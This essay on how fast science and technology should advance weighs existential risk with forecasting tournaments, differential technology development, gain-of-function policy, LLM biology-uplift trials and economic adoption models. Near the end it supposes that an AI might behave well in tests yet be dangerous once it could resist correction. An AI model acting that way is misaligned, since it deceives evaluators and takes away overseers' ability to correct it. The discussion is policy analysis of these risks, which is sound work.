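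The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts seem to have expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always predicted that there would be no existential catastrophe would also be right every time until one happened.

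The institute found no relationship between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the results give little guidance about whom to believe on extinction. They do weaken the case for trusting superforecasters on AI, the subject on which the groups disagreed most. But the experts' better record on AI progress doesn't show that they are right about the danger, because AI could improve much faster than people expect without killing anyone.

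Combining forecasts made them considerably more accurate, because many individual errors cancelled out. Combining them can't correct an error that most people share, such as the general underestimate of AI progress. Some uncertainty would also remain even if everyone agreed. In a newer panel that the institute surveys repeatedly about AI, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

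Forecasts can also depend on mistaken beliefs about the present. In a survey on biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year. This rose to 1.5 percent for 2028 if large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, showed certain abilities by early 2026. The institute concluded that the experts were underestimating what LLMs could already do. An expert who had not kept up with AI could therefore give a forecast five times lower than her own reasoning implies.

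### What the disagreement means for science policy

Clancy uses the tournament's forecasts to try to answer his main question, whether faster science does more good than harm. He imagines a one-year pause in science, which would leave all later incomes about 0.25 percent lower and set medical progress back by about seven months. These losses would come slowly, because a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person.

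In return, the pause would delay the time of perils by one year. Clancy uses the term more narrowly than Sagan, to mean a period when small groups can engineer deadly viruses. He expects it to begin around 2038. An engineered virus could spread across the world in weeks, so the dangers from a discovery may arrive long before most of its benefits.

He starts with a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each year of the time of perils, and let U be the value of a lifetime. An extra year of danger costs 2dU, because if the child dies the grandchild will never be born. A year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 percent better through higher income and 0.261 percent better through health. Science is worthwhile if

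2dU < (0.00125 + 0.00261)U

so d has to be below about 0.19 percent a year. Clancy's full models put the limit between 0.13 and 0.15 percent. From the tournament, he derives a d of 0.0021 percent for superforecasters and 0.0385 percent for experts. Both are well below the limit. If engineered pandemics could kill many people but never end civilisation, the two groups could disagree by a factor of 18 and still support the same policy.

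Extinction would also destroy everything humanity might achieve later. The expected loss from bringing the time of perils forward by a year is therefore roughly the annual extinction risk during that period multiplied by the value of the long-run future. Clancy measures that value in years of the present world's well-being. The ranges in the table come from two models of how science improves health.

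| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra extinction risk per year | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the future above which faster science does more harm than good | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

In the model with slower medical progress, the superforecasters' figures make a year of science worth about 0.03 years (eleven days) of the present world's well-being. Dividing 0.03 years by an extinction risk of 0.0000016 gives the 19,000 years in the table.

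If income keeps growing by 1 percent a year and the population stays constant, the same model can be expressed in terms of discount rates. A pause is better for anyone who discounts the future at less than about 1.4 percent a year on the experts' figures, but the threshold falls to about 0.05 percent on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy notes that official American guidance from 2023 goes as low as 1.1 percent for the most distant effects. An official using that rate should pause science if the experts are right and continue if the superforecasters are right.

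Someone who wanted only to minimise existential risk would favour the pause on either group's figures, because in the basic model science can neither end the time of perils nor make it safer. Clancy also considers a version in which better science reduces the danger. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that the world changes so much that the time of perils ends, so this period lasts about 50 years on average. To make up for bringing the time of perils forward by one year, better science would have to cut the annual extinction risk by about a fiftieth, or 2 percent. Clancy estimates that a year of science normally reduces ordinary mortality by only 0.26 percent.

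Science might do much better than that in an emergency. During the covid-19 pandemic, researchers started more clinical trials than the potential death toll would have predicted. If faster science brings forward the end of the time of perils as much as its beginning, it doesn't lengthen the danger. Researchers may also have already published the dangerous discoveries, so that misusing them requires only further progress in AI. A pause in basic science would then reduce income and health without delaying the misuse.

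Clancy gives a one in four chance that the experts are right about the danger, an even chance that a pause could still help, and an even chance that faster science wouldn't lead to safety sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He declines to calculate a final answer from this because he distrusts models that go so far beyond past experience. But a 6 percent chance that the experts' figure applies contributes about nine times as much expected extinction risk as the superforecasters' figure. Including it would lower the 19,000-year limit to about 2,000 years.

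### What experiments can settle

Experiments can test some of the assumptions behind these forecasts, such as the assumption that LLMs will help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this, in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no LLMs. The others could also use the leading LLMs of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

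Only four of the 77 people in the LLM group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent), so the difference could easily be chance. The data are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with LLMs and 12 percent without.

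LLMs did seem to help with some of the work. In the LLM group, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. The LLM group also generally got further through the steps of each task. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that LLMs make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

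LLMs made a much larger difference when the work was done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with LLMs also did better than experts without LLMs on three of the four sets of tasks where the two could be compared. Laboratory work requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM.

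The laboratory trial is good evidence that the LLMs of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the worst cases, which would probably involve people with more skill, more time or better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that advanced AI could do. They also provided the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Even a precise result would supply only one part of the risk calculation, which also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how far a virus would spread.

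A larger trial could measure the effect of LLMs more precisely. It would need about 700 participants, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent success rate. It would also have to be quick. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks of the original trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended.

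## Why technologies are hard to sort into dangerous and protective

In the three-stage example, bringing forward only the protective technology raised the chance of survival, and speeding up everything else lowered it. A policymaker who could tell protective technologies from dangerous ones would therefore have a good policy without knowing the best overall speed. But many technologies are both protective and dangerous, and the effect of others depends on who has them or how widely people use them.

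### Differential technology development

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's 2002 strategy of delaying technologies that raise risk and advancing those that lower it into a principle for research funders, regulators and companies. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish four kinds of technology:

- Risk-increasing technologies do gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe.
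- Safety technologies reduce that harm by modifying the risk-increasing technology, as carbon capture does for a coal power station.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying the technology that causes it.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits at less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

The journal version, Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, gives the same approach a new name.

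The approach seems to avoid the choice between faster and slower progress because it concerns the order in which technologies arrive. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg imagines people inventing vaccines before they began long sea voyages. He thinks that nothing in the science ruled this out and that it would have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. If people had developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements on other planets by the time nuclear war became possible.

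It also depends less on bans, which have a mixed record. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide and enforce. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held mainly because few people want it. The American government's attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because computer code is so easy to copy. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. If Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is right and people eventually develop every important capability that is feasible, a ban can only delay a technology, and the protections that exist when it arrives matter a great deal.

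Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile, just as locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Even without a legal ban, public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

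Speeding up a technology can work well. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it to about a tenth. Governments and companies supported solar power for decades before it was competitive, partly because they wanted a substitute for fossil fuels. Sandberg adds that new money for a desirable field usually meets less resistance than cuts to a dangerous one.

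### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version of this strategy in a 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's general enthusiasm for technology but called for more caution about AI. He develops the idea further in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't require trust in a central authority.

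His example is a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring gives early warning, pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. Buildings already filter their air, so the outbreak dies out in two months even if only 60 percent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive.

Buterin insists on decentralisation because a central authority can itself be dangerous. He notes that research funded by several governments may have caused the covid-19 pandemic. He also thinks that militaries are the most likely to create a catastrophic superintelligence, and that governments would exempt them from any safety law.

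The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that superintelligence may be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build all these defences first. Society would then also have to slow down the dangerous technology. His first answer is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Large AI computers could contain a chip that stops them unless three international bodies sign an approval every week.

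With this addition, the strategy now requires a choice between faster and slower. Someone has to decide when to slow AI down, and cutting computing power would also stop AI research on vaccines, software security and AI safety.

### Disagreement about what counts as protective

Nielsen reports that one well-informed person will often call a technology "obviously" defensive while another calls it "obviously" offensive. Brain-computer interfaces might help humans keep up with superintelligent AI, or let companies and governments control people's minds. Critics of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme argued that even a missile shield, which sounds purely defensive, could be dangerous, because a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first, and its rival might do something rash before the shield was ready.

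The same reasoning applies to purely medical protection. A state that had vaccinated its own people could release a virus against everyone else. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall, but he says this use might matter in particular cases, such as a vaccine developed for a biological weapons programme.

In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies most worth promoting, because superintelligence could speed up defences against nanotechnology and surveillance could help to enforce rules. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He suspects that people classify technologies according to the danger they are worried about. Around 2002 that danger was nanotechnology, so AI seemed protective, but far more people now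 worry about AI itself.

Governments can misjudge a technology's danger even when they have specialists looking for it. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber, as Sandberg recounts.

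Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they follow from its defining feature, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. For example, physicists knew that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than conventional ones long before anyone built them, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. General-purpose technologies such as AI are the hardest to judge, because most of their effects are indirect.

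### Research that makes pathogens more transmissible

Some research on pathogens is harder to classify than Sandberg's test suggests. If scientists deliberately make a dangerous virus spread more easily, the risk of an accident or misuse is obvious from the start, but the same experiment may also help people prepare for a natural pandemic. Researchers call knowledge or technology with both harmful and beneficial applications "dual use".

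In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Supporters said the results showed which mutations to look for in wild viruses and helped justify work on vaccines. Critics said the researchers had created a potential pandemic virus and shown others how to do the same. Both descriptions are accurate, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how much the results improve preparation and how likely an escape or an attack is.

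In October 2014 the American government paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later allowed about half of them to continue. Some of these adapted the MERS virus to infect mice. Treatments are hard to test without infected mice, but making a virus infect a new species also seems dangerous.

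A review system replaced the pause in December 2017. Health officials had to weigh the risks and benefits of proposed experiments that could create an enhanced version of a potential pandemic pathogen. The rules excluded modifications made for surveillance or vaccine production. Whether a modified virus counted as "enhanced" could therefore depend on the researcher's purpose, although that purpose makes no difference to how dangerous the virus is if it escapes. Very few projects went through the full review.

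In 2024 the government announced broader rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that required officials to revise or replace them within 120 days. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they did, and ended such funding in countries of concern, including China. Its definition includes making a pathogen resistant to drugs or changing which species it infects, if the work could have significant consequences for society. Laboratories do some of this work to learn how resistance arises, so officials still had to judge each project. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, but officials missed the deadline for the new policy.

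For more than a decade, officials have changed the definition, the reviewers and the exemptions without settling which experiments make the world safer. A funding rule also covers only work that the government pays for. Sandberg suggests instead speeding up protections, such as universal vaccines, against the whole class of pathogens under study, and building weaknesses into the modified viruses. This would reduce the danger even without agreement on the value of the research, but officials would still have to decide whether the research should continue in the meantime.

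### Asteroid deflection

Even asteroid deflection, which looks like the clearest case of a protective technology because the danger comes from nature, could be dangerous. In a 1994 paper, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that a system able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. They argued that building such a system too early might create a greater danger than the one it removed.

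Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. A perfect deflection system would prevent these impacts, but it would do more harm than good if the chance of someone using it to cause one were above one in 500,000 a year. Nobody could show that every future government with such a system would keep the chance of misuse that low for centuries.

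The weapon may also be hard to use. An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth misses if someone moves its path by a little more than one Earth radius, in almost any direction. To make an asteroid that would pass at the Moon's distance hit the Earth, someone would have to move its path by about 60 Earth radii in the right direction. A system designed only for defence might not be powerful or precise enough to do that.

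On the other hand, an attacker would have more asteroids to choose from. A circle with the radius of the Moon's orbit has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc, so, ignoring the Earth's gravity, about 3,600 asteroids pass inside the Moon's distance for every one that hits. But an asteroid a kilometre across passes that close only about once every 140 years, so an attacker would have to either wait or build a much more powerful system.

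Astronomers can find large asteroids and calculate their paths decades ahead, so governments could wait until they saw a threat before building a deflection system, which could also be used as a weapon. Classifying detection and deflection separately is more useful than classifying asteroid defence as a whole. This separation works because governments would probably have years of warning of an asteroid impact, which they would not have with an engineered virus.

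### Training language models on human feedback

Safety technologies work by modifying a risky technology, so they can also make it more useful and speed up the development of more advanced versions. The best-known dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers from a model and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

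Researchers who worried about AI safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, because nobody can write down everything that people want from an AI. The method also made language models much better products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of money and many competitors into the field.

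Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He accepted that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so hastens dangerous capabilities. But he thought the effect was small, because simpler techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate the models for longer, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. Critics replied that ChatGPT was a turning point for investment in AI, and that even a modest contribution to it might outweigh what researchers learned about safety from RLHF.

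The earlier timing model can be used to compare the two effects. Suppose the transition risk from AI would be 20 percent when it arrives, other safety research lowers this risk at a rate of 10 percent a year, and the background risk is 0.2 percent a year. A safety technique that brings AI forward by one year then has to cut the transition risk by about 9 percent of its value to break even. If other safety research lowers the risk at a rate of 50 percent a year, the technique has to cut it by about 39 percent, because the lost year of research would have reduced the risk much more.

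It is unknown whether human feedback passes this test, because nobody has measured its effect on the arrival of superintelligence or on the danger. We can see the products it improved, but not what would have happened without it. Christiano and his critics could agree on every fact about how the method works and still classify it differently.

### How the balance changes with scale

Whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more can also depend on how much of it they have. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine how the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, changes when both sides invest more. They write the attacker's expected success as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. If doubling both investments raises F, growth in investment favours the attacker, and if it lowers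 F, growth favours the defender.

In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit unknown software flaws, growth in investment favours attackers at first and defenders once investment is high enough. More resources initially let the attacker exploit more of the places the defender has left uncovered, but eventually the defender covers nearly all of them. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, which is almost useless because the enemy can go round it. Germany invaded France in 1940 by avoiding the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

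A simplified example shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The defender fixes every flaw they find, and the attacker gets in by finding at least one that remains. The chance of a successful attack is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance of a successful attack |
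|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 38.5% |
| 50% | 94.4% |
| 95% | 38.5% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

An AI tool that raised p from 5 to 50 percent for everyone would look like an offensive technology, while a better version that raised it from 50 to 99 percent would look defensive, even though both tools raise p. A regulator who studied only the early tool would want to stop the line of research that eventually made software safe. But continuing the research means going through a dangerous period when p is at intermediate values, and a serious enough attack could happen during that period.

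The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it may apply to defence against swarms of drones but probably not to missile defence. For biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Fixing a software flaw can protect every computer that receives the update, whereas protecting people from a new virus means reaching billions of them. More investment in biology might therefore help attackers for much longer than investment in software would, or indefinitely.

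Even where growth eventually favours defence, defenders have to spend the money on it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies that are slow to improve their security. In the example above, an organisation that still finds only 5 percent of its flaws while attackers find 50 percent faces a 99.8 percent chance of a successful attack.

### Sorting users instead of technologies

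If a technology is neither dangerous nor protective in itself, policy could distinguish between its users instead. Similarly, Bostrom suggested in 2002 that a development helping attack and defence equally could still improve security if responsible countries made it first.

An AI company whose model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws could at first give the full model only to vetted security teams and offer the public a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. It could widen access later. The aim is to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers can use similar tools.

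The software example shows when this helps. If only defenders have the new tool, and it raises their chance of finding a flaw from 5 to 50 percent, the chance of a successful attack falls from 38.5 to 22.4 percent. When attackers get an equally good tool, the chance rises to 94.4 percent if defenders haven't improved further in the meantime. If defenders can by then find and fix 95 percent of flaws, it stays at 22.4 percent.

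These figures assume that the two sides find flaws independently. If the attackers later rely on the same model, they may mostly find flaws that defenders have already fixed, in which case the head start is worth much more. The benefit also depends on how quickly fixes reach the organisations that need them. A vetted security team can find a flaw in widely used software within hours, but a hospital with old computers may take months to install the fix. Publishing the fix may also reveal the flaw to attackers.

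Evidence that defenders gained would therefore have to show, beyond the number of flaws they found, that organisations fixed those flaws before attackers could exploit them and that successful attacks became rarer or less damaging than they would otherwise have been. Refusals in the public version would also limit defenders who are not on the list, including many of the small organisations that most need help.

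Security researchers may not be giving defence priority either. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security research and finds that 11 cite more papers on attacks than on defences. In the most extreme survey, attack papers outnumber defence papers by more than 34 to one. The count suggests that defences are often developed in response to attacks, which is the reverse of what differential technology development recommends. But it doesn't show that attack research does harm, because defenders often learn about a weakness from a published attack.

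Sorting users works best when somebody controls a bottleneck. Nielsen gives the example of the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for making computer chips. The United States pressured it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told him that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to replicate, and he thinks rivals might need more than a decade to catch up. AI models are much easier to copy than ASML's machines. If someone steals a model or builds an equivalent, the list of approved users no longer matters, just as export controls could not stop people from copying encryption software.

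Somebody also has to decide who counts as a defender. Many governments would include their own military and intelligence agencies, which attack other countries' computers as well as protecting their own. Two rival states could each give their own hackers early access in the name of defence.

*Beyond Defensive Technology* discusses whether people could build technologies that work only when used for defence. Nobody would then need to judge the user, but the device would need a reliable way to detect an attack. People can easily defeat the purpose of existing locks on dangerous technology. In the 1960s the United States began to fit nuclear weapons with devices that prevent their use without a code. According to Sandberg, the military resented the devices and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

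### Whether imperfect sorting is good enough

Defenders of differential technology development accept that people will misclassify some technologies. Sandberg replies that unreliable judgement can still be useful, since it is fairly obvious that solar power is good on balance and a new long-lasting poison is bad. Sandbrink and colleagues claim only that predicting a technology's effects and influencing its timing are both "sometimes viable". Nielsen agrees that it is often clear whether an existing technology, such as fire-resistant building material, reduces risk, but he doubts that we can judge the long-run effects of new technologies, which are the ones the strategy was meant for.

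Some new protections also look like safe choices. Quantum computers may eventually break most of today's encryption, so researchers are developing methods that can withstand them. The danger is specific, the protection acts on it directly, and the new methods don't help anyone build a quantum computer. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is similar, because it makes dangerous sequences harder to obtain without making them easier to design. Sandberg observes that people often disagree about whether a technology is good, but less about what would make it safer.

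How accurate the sorting needs to be depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a funder supports projects that seem protective. Each one that really is protective lowers cumulative risk by an amount g, and each one that is actually dangerous raises it by an amount l. If a fraction q of the projects are protective, the programme lowers total risk when

q > l/(g + l)

If mistakes do as much harm as successes do good, a funder has to be right about whether a technology is protective more than half the time to do more good than harm. If a mistake does ten times as much harm, the funder has to be right more than about 91 percent of the time. Even if air filters and virology seem equally likely to be protective, this supports funding air filters and being much more careful with virology, because a mistake about air filters would probably waste money, while a mistake about a virus could start a pandemic.

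Good projects are more likely to get support when there are many funders, since only one has to recognise a project's value. If each of ten funders has a 30 percent chance of recognising it, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will fund the project. Sandberg sees this as a strength of the approach. However, if each funder has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a protective one, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will fund it. Independent assessments are therefore most useful if funders share them before anyone funds the work.

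Nielsen recommends historical studies of technologies that turned out unexpectedly well or badly, and repeated independent assessments of current ones. A historical study could test the defenders' claim directly. Researchers would ask assessors to classify technologies from several decades ago using only what people knew at the time, then compare the answers with what happened. The sample would have to include obscure work like Ufimtsev's as well as famous successes, or the assessors would look more accurate than they were. The researchers would also have to estimate whether extra funding changed when each technology arrived, because correct sorting achieves nothing if funding doesn't affect the timing. Even if the assessors did well, some doubt about existential risk would remain, because the sample would include no technology that could have caused an existential catastrophe, and so none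 of the mistakes that matter most.

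## Acting before the danger is understood or after it is entrenched

When a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, change is usually slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood the larger effects, towns and jobs depended on cars.

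*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes harder to change because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it, and because groups form that have an interest in keeping it. For example, oil refineries and car engines came to depend on leaded petrol. The last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021, almost a century after companies introduced it.

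Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily correct, and to watch for signs of error. This advice is sensible when the errors are ones people would survive.

### Why existential risk sharpens the dilemma

Many safety rules exist because something went wrong. The United States tightened its drug laws in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative sold in other countries, caused thousands of birth defects. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because an existential catastrophe leaves nobody able to apply the lesson.

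We can still learn about a large accident from smaller ones if they have the same causes. For example, a laboratory leak that infects three people shows how a leak that infects everyone might begin. We learn almost nothing about how an AI might seize power from a biased hiring program, because the causes are different.

A long period without accidents is also reassuring, but waiting for that reassurance can be dangerous. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause extinction after 20 years of use on average. If humanity survives 20 years of use, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 percent. But humanity would have taken a 12.6 percent risk of extinction to learn this. If laboratory work could teach people as much, it would provide the same reassurance without that risk.

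### When it pays to wait for information

Waiting for information is worthwhile if the information could change a decision that people can't later undo. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a technology, such as AI, that could spread through every sector of the economy. The technology improves faster than the one it would replace, but it may also cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it suffer lasting damage because they can't switch back.

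Society should adopt the technology in a sector when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)N/(ρ − g_N)]

O and N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are the rates at which they improve. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ measures the damage it would do there after a disaster. μ is the current probability that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is dangerous, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. ρ is the discount rate.

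The left side is the extra output from adopting the technology now. The right side is the annual chance of a disaster that traps the sector, multiplied by the loss if that happens. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so adoption eventually becomes worthwhile everywhere.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent initial probability of danger, a disaster that would arrive after 20 years on average, and a 50 percent chance that a sector could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The table compares two growth rates for the new technology using their formula.

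| Years without a disaster | Probability that the technology is dangerous | Sectors using it at 2.6% growth | Sectors using it at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

After the first few decades, society should be slower to adopt a faster-growing technology, even though it offers more. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes it worse to be unable to abandon the technology. More of the benefit also lies in the distant future, so a few years of delay lose a smaller share of it.

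This result holds only if the damage is larger than the technology's output. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Irreversibility matters even more, because if every sector could always switch back, η would be zero and society should use the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

Private companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the sectors where it could harm society most aren't necessarily those where the companies would lose most. A rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date can change that order, whereas a uniform tax only slows adoption in every sector.

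The model fits existential risk imperfectly. It measures damage as lost output, which may be wrong for threats to life, as Acemoglu and Lensman note, citing Jones. It also assumes that the technology harms only the sectors that have adopted it. If its use in one sector could end humanity, keeping it out of the others would not protect the people in them.

### When learning requires use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that their advice can reverse if people learn about harm only through use.

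His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. The planner then decides how widely to use it in the second period.

Suppose using the technology everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 27 percent chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 4 per period. The expected net benefit is 1 − 0.27 × 4, or −0.08 per period, so a planner who could not learn whether the technology is harmful would never use it.

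If use is reversible, the planner should adopt the technology everywhere at once. Doing so loses 0.08 on average in the first period but reveals whether the technology is harmful. The technology has a 73 percent chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the expected total is 0.65.

If use can't be reversed, adopting the technology everywhere at once has an expected value of −0.16, because the planner can't act on what she learns. The best plan is to start with about 45 percent of the economy and expand if no harm appears. This has an expected value of about 0.08, so some use is worthwhile even though it is irreversible and the technology looks harmful on average.

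If laboratory research could reveal the harm with the same 45 percent probability, the planner should keep the technology out of use in the first period, and the expected value would rise to about 0.28. Whether the planner should wait therefore depends on whether people can learn about the harm without using the technology. Irreversibility makes early use worse in either case, but it is a reason to wait for information only if the information will arrive without early use.

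Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for medicines and many physical products, but he thinks they work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a laboratory test can't show how AI will affect students' motivation over several years. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while it is still possible to limit them.

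Gans mainly considers misinformation, lost jobs and weak cybersecurity, which people would survive. If the only sign of harm is extinction, people cannot learn from using the technology, because nobody is left to make a second decision. Small-scale use can help with existential risk only if the danger appears at small scale first, and it is disputed whether this would happen with AI. Tests in closed environments can reveal some dangerous abilities, but an AI might behave well in tests and still be dangerous once it had enough control to resist correction.

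### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both from using a technology and from the passage of time. A company decides how far to scale up the technology and can never scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society, because it receives a large share of any gains or escapes part of any harm.

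They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the limit at the pace at which she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself and knew only what she knows now. The company pays no tax as long as it stays within the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy in their model has a better worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. If the company knows nothing extra and goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets what the regulator would have achieved alone. If the company goes more slowly, it must have a reason to be cautious, and because it likes risk more than society does, that reason also justifies the slower pace for society.

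In a rough numerical example, a company receives the full benefit of a safe technology but bears only half the net loss from a harmful one. Without regulation, it would start by using the technology in about 90 percent of the economy, and society would lose 0.08 on average. Capping that initial use at 45 percent would instead give society an average gain of 0.08. If the company privately discovered that the technology was harmful, it would not use it at all.

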